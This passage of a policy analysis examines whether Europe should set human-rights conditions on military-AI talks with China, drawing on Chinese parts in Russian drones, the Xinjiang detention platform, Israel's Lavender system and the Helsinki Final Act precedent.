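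The percentages also overstate the growth in China's sales. China's share of Russia's imports of the listed goods almost tripled, from 32% in 2021 to 89% in 2023, but Sher found that the total had fallen by 45% since the war began. If the 2021 total is set at 100, China's sales rose from 32 to 49, or by about half. Higher prices account for some of that growth. Fortune (2025) reports a Bank of Finland study in which the median price of sanctioned goods from China rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for other suppliers. Russia may not have been getting more Chinese goods overall than before the war. The exception is machine tools, the only group on the list that Russia has imported in larger amounts, and a factory can use them to make weapons for years.

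Some deliveries are more directly connected to drones. *China says it didn't start the war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre to a sanctioned Russian drone factory, allegedly enough for 1,300 attack drones. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how journalists posing as a Russian military supplier asked the manufacturer for 500 modems, and it sent an invoice for $2.87 million without objecting to military use.

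The evidence about AI is thinner. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone's computer combines a Chinese circuit board with a Jetson Orin, an AI module made by the American company Nvidia. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) concludes that Russian developers increasingly rely on Chinese components to put AI into drones. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports a Chinese camera in a jet-powered drone and the same Nvidia module in a new cruise missile, where it "may indicate" the use of AI.

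The most advanced part in these weapons is therefore American, although Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, notes that few people have publicly tried to trace how the modules reached Russia. Chinese companies are supplying parts for the kind of weapon that China's diplomats discuss in Geneva, but the Ukrainian findings do not show that the Chinese government supplied targeting software or that Chinese engineers wrote any. The V2U would probably not count as unacceptable under China's own test of five characteristics, since it looks for particular targets and nobody has reported that it learns in flight.

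### Sanctions and retaliation

The EU was slow to punish Chinese suppliers. In 2023 it proposed export bans on five Chinese firms, then dropped them after China objected and some member states hesitated, according to The Irish Times' *EU proposes sanctions on Chinese firms aiding Russian war effort* (2024). The EU listed its first companies from mainland China in February 2024. Its twentieth package of sanctions covered up to 56 companies, many of them Chinese, according to Skujins's *China is a ‘very big problem’ for EU sanctions against Russia* (2026). China responded by cutting off seven European defence companies from Chinese products.

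The EU's twenty-first sanctions package, adopted on 23 July 2026, targeted 14 companies from China and Hong Kong. The next day, China banned exports of dual-use goods to 14 EU entities, including Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the ban a response to the sanctions. OSW's *China hits Europe's defence industry* (2026), a Polish analysis, describes the speed and intensity of China's response as unprecedented. Chinese diplomats had given the EU informal assurances that the companies would stop dealing with Russia, but OSW found no lasting reduction in those dealings.

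In October the EU adopted its largest set of sanctions listings yet, almost 1,600. In the Xinhua report *欧盟成员国外长通过针对俄军工产业近1600项制裁名单*, 张 and 陈 (2026) count 826 Russian firms and 743 of their chief executives among them, so few of the listings can be Chinese suppliers.

China says it "has never supplied lethal weapons to any party to the conflict" (RFE/RL, 2025). It also calls its trade with Russia normal and rejects sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. China's mission in Brussels calls the country's position "objective and just" and says China has worked for peace talks (Global Times, *China rejects EU's blame-shifting on Ukraine crisis*, 2026). David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, told Skujins that Chinese officials "don't feel they're doing anything wrong".

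China's denial that it supplies finished weapons is plausible, and no treaty obliges it to adopt the EU's sanctions. China's claim to control dual-use exports strictly is much harder to believe after the modem invoice. Sher suggests that supplying components instead of weapons lets Beijing support a partner it does not want to lose while keeping some deniability. Officials familiar with a July 2025 meeting told reporters that Wang Yi had told Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, that China could not accept a Russian defeat because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. Beijing did not confirm the remark.

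### Software that picked people for detention

Police in Xinjiang have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform since about 2016. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phone scanners and officials who visit people at home. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officials use to report to the platform and examined its code with a German security company. In 2019 it reported that the app required officials to record details such as blood type and electricity use. Officials also had to investigate people who avoided their neighbours, seldom used the front door or had installed one of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp.

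According to a classified police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

China called the leaked papers fabricated. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, which it says closed in 2019, and its policing as a defence against terrorism after attacks such as the one at Kunming railway station in 2014, in which attackers killed 31 people. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. Most of the evidence dates from before 2020, and outsiders cannot investigate freely in Xinjiang. Much of the platform that Human Rights Watch examined applied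 simple rules to a large database, so calling it AI may be an overstatement.

On 22 March 2021 the EU froze the assets of four Xinjiang officials and a police bureau, its first sanctions on China over human rights since 1989. Its stated reasons included the use of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a big data system for tracking Uyghurs. China retaliated the same day with sanctions on ten people and four organisations, including five members of the European Parliament and the think tank MERICS. In May the Parliament voted 599 to 30 to suspend its work on an investment agreement with China until Beijing lifted those sanctions. China lifted its sanctions on members of the Parliament in April 2025, but the agreement remains unratified.

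The policing platform flags people in much the same way as the military targeting software that Blanchard and Bruun describe. An army occupying a town could use similar software. The company that built the platform belongs to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned firm that also makes radars and command systems for the PLA.

Police officers formally decided whom to detain in Xinjiang, so a rule that required only a human decision would have protected nobody there. A shared standard of "ethical" use could also fail to protect people. China's 2021 position paper leaves room for "national or regional ethical norms", and Beijing maintains that its policing in Xinjiang protects human rights by preventing terrorism. If European governments endorsed "ethical" or "people-centred" military AI without defining those terms, China could claim that they had accepted its definition.

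A better text would name the practices it rules out. For example, the two sides could agree that no army may select people for attack or detention because of their ethnicity or religion, or only because their daily habits fit a pattern. China could sign this without admitting anything about Xinjiang, but people could later quote it against China.

### Three answers to the problem

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has said since 2023 that China's conduct towards Russia's war would be a "determining factor" in its relations with the EU. The European Parliament set an explicit condition when it froze the investment agreement. Neither has set such a condition for talks on military AI, but their reasoning would apply there too, because China wants recognition as a responsible power and Europe should not grant it unconditionally while Chinese parts reach Russian factories.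 Some evidence suggests that pressure can work. Risinger and colleagues found that India's sales to Russia of one group of listed goods fell from $137 million in August 2024 to $7 million in September, after an American warning to Indian banks. But cancelling arms talks would put less pressure on Beijing, which would lose only a meeting, whereas the Indian banks risked losing access to the dollar.

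Shea argues that refusing to talk would not improve human rights, and Bauer and Wu's ten areas for cooperation fit that view. The EU already discusses arms control alongside human rights and the war. EEAS's *China* (2025) records a meeting at which Kallas urged Wang to end material support for Russia's arms industry, raised human rights and agreed with him on the importance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing also prefers to keep arms control separate from these disputes, as it treats Xinjiang as an internal affair and denies being a party to the war. But it suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

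Europe could limit its cooperation with China to preventing accidents. Joe Biden's administration wanted "guardrails" against an accidental war and in November 2023 persuaded Xi to restore military contacts. Most of the proposals published by the Chinese and European experts in the Track II talks also concern errors and incidents. Governments that take this position do not have to pretend that they share values with Beijing, but it leaves a lot out. A hotline between navies, for example, would do nothing about the V2U or software that draws up lists of people to kill.

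### The charge of double standards

Chinese officials accuse the West of prolonging the war by arming Ukraine and of blaming China for ordinary trade. The legal argument is weak because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion and other states may help it. The trade argument is a little better. *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* (Hood) describes how Ukraine's own drone makers rely so heavily on Chinese components that they required a waiver from EU procurement rules. *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* (Fulco) finds that they depend on China far less than in 2022 but still cannot replace some essential parts. Chinese companies evidently sell to both sides, though this does not excuse a company that knowingly supplies a Russian arms factory.

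Europe's position is more awkward when its partners use AI to find targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking information and that analysts had to verify each target. Germany, one of Israel's main arms suppliers, restricted exports for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them. In June 2025 an EU review found indications that Israel had breached its human rights obligations under its agreement with the EU, but the member states did not suspend the agreement that year. NATO bought a version of Maven, the targeting system that American forces later used against Iran.

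European companies have also sold surveillance technology to China. In 2020 Amnesty International traced products from France, Sweden and the Netherlands to Chinese police forces or research institutes, including a university in Xinjiang.

None of this makes the detentions in Xinjiang more acceptable, but it does weaken any condition that Europe applies to China alone. A German diplomat who asks how long a Chinese officer has to check a computer's recommendation should expect China to ask the same about Israel's use of Lavender. Germany's answer will be more convincing if it has already put the question to Israel.

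### What Helsinki offers as a precedent

Western governments had faced this choice before, with the Soviet bloc. On 1 August 1975, 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered security, trade and human rights in one text that was not legally binding. The Soviet Union got a promise it had wanted for twenty years, that nobody would change Europe's post-war borders by force. It also hoped for trade and technology. In return, it accepted a principle on human rights, promises to let divided families reunite, and advance notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops.

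The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured worried colleagues that their government would keep control of its domestic affairs under the Helsinki Final Act. He was right at first. Soviet newspapers printed the text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations, but the police arrested him within a year. Dissidents in several countries kept citing the act, however, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up meetings. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that this helped bring down communist rule. Others give more weight to economic failure and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

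In 1986, eleven years after the original agreement, the same 35 states also strengthened its military part. They lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse.

Other Cold War agreements resemble the three positions more closely:

| Agreement | How it treated human rights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American trade law of 1974 | As a condition: trade benefits only for communist states that let people emigrate | Moscow rejected the terms. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the fall had begun earlier. |
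| Missile treaties of 1972 and 1979 | Separately | Both sides accepted limits. The US Senate never approved the second treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Not at all | American and Soviet officers kept meeting to review dangerous encounters, even after Afghanistan. |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | In the same text as security | Little changed at once. Dissidents and diplomats used the text for years. |

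This record favours agreeing on accident prevention without conditions. Conditions set in advance have the worst results, though the evidence comes from only one trade law. Helsinki supports pressing for human rights during negotiations instead. Western negotiators did not ask Moscow to free its prisoners before talks began, but they held out for wording on human rights before they signed. Europeans could insist on similar wording in any joint statement on ethical AI and, if China refused, drop the statement but keep the hotline.

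The comparison with the Helsinki Final Act fails in several respects. Moscow wanted acceptance of Europe's postwar borders, which Western Europe could give without betraying its principles because the borders were not going to move anyway. China wants looser export controls, an end to the arms embargo and support on Taiwan, which would be far greater concessions for Europe. NATO and Soviet troops also faced each other across Germany, so both sides urgently needed to know about exercises, whereas European ships meet the PLA only occasionally.

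The biggest difference from Helsinki is that Europeans could not rely on citizens in China to hold Beijing to a text. The Helsinki text became useful because people such as Orlov took it up. In 2008 Chinese intellectuals published Charter 08, modelled on a Czechoslovak appeal that had cited Helsinki. One of its main authors, Liu Xiaobo, was sentenced to eleven years in prison and died in custody in 2017. In Xinjiang, software that flags people for avoiding their neighbours would probably detect a group like Orlov's soon after it formed.

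At Helsinki, Moscow signed a promise about borders that it later broke in Ukraine, which is a warning against relying on declarations. But Western governments did not treat Soviet arms supplies to an enemy as a reason to stay away. They signed three months after North Vietnam had captured Saigon with Soviet weapons. Today's war is in Europe, however, and a Polish or Lithuanian minister would find it much harder to sign beside China while it supplies Russia.
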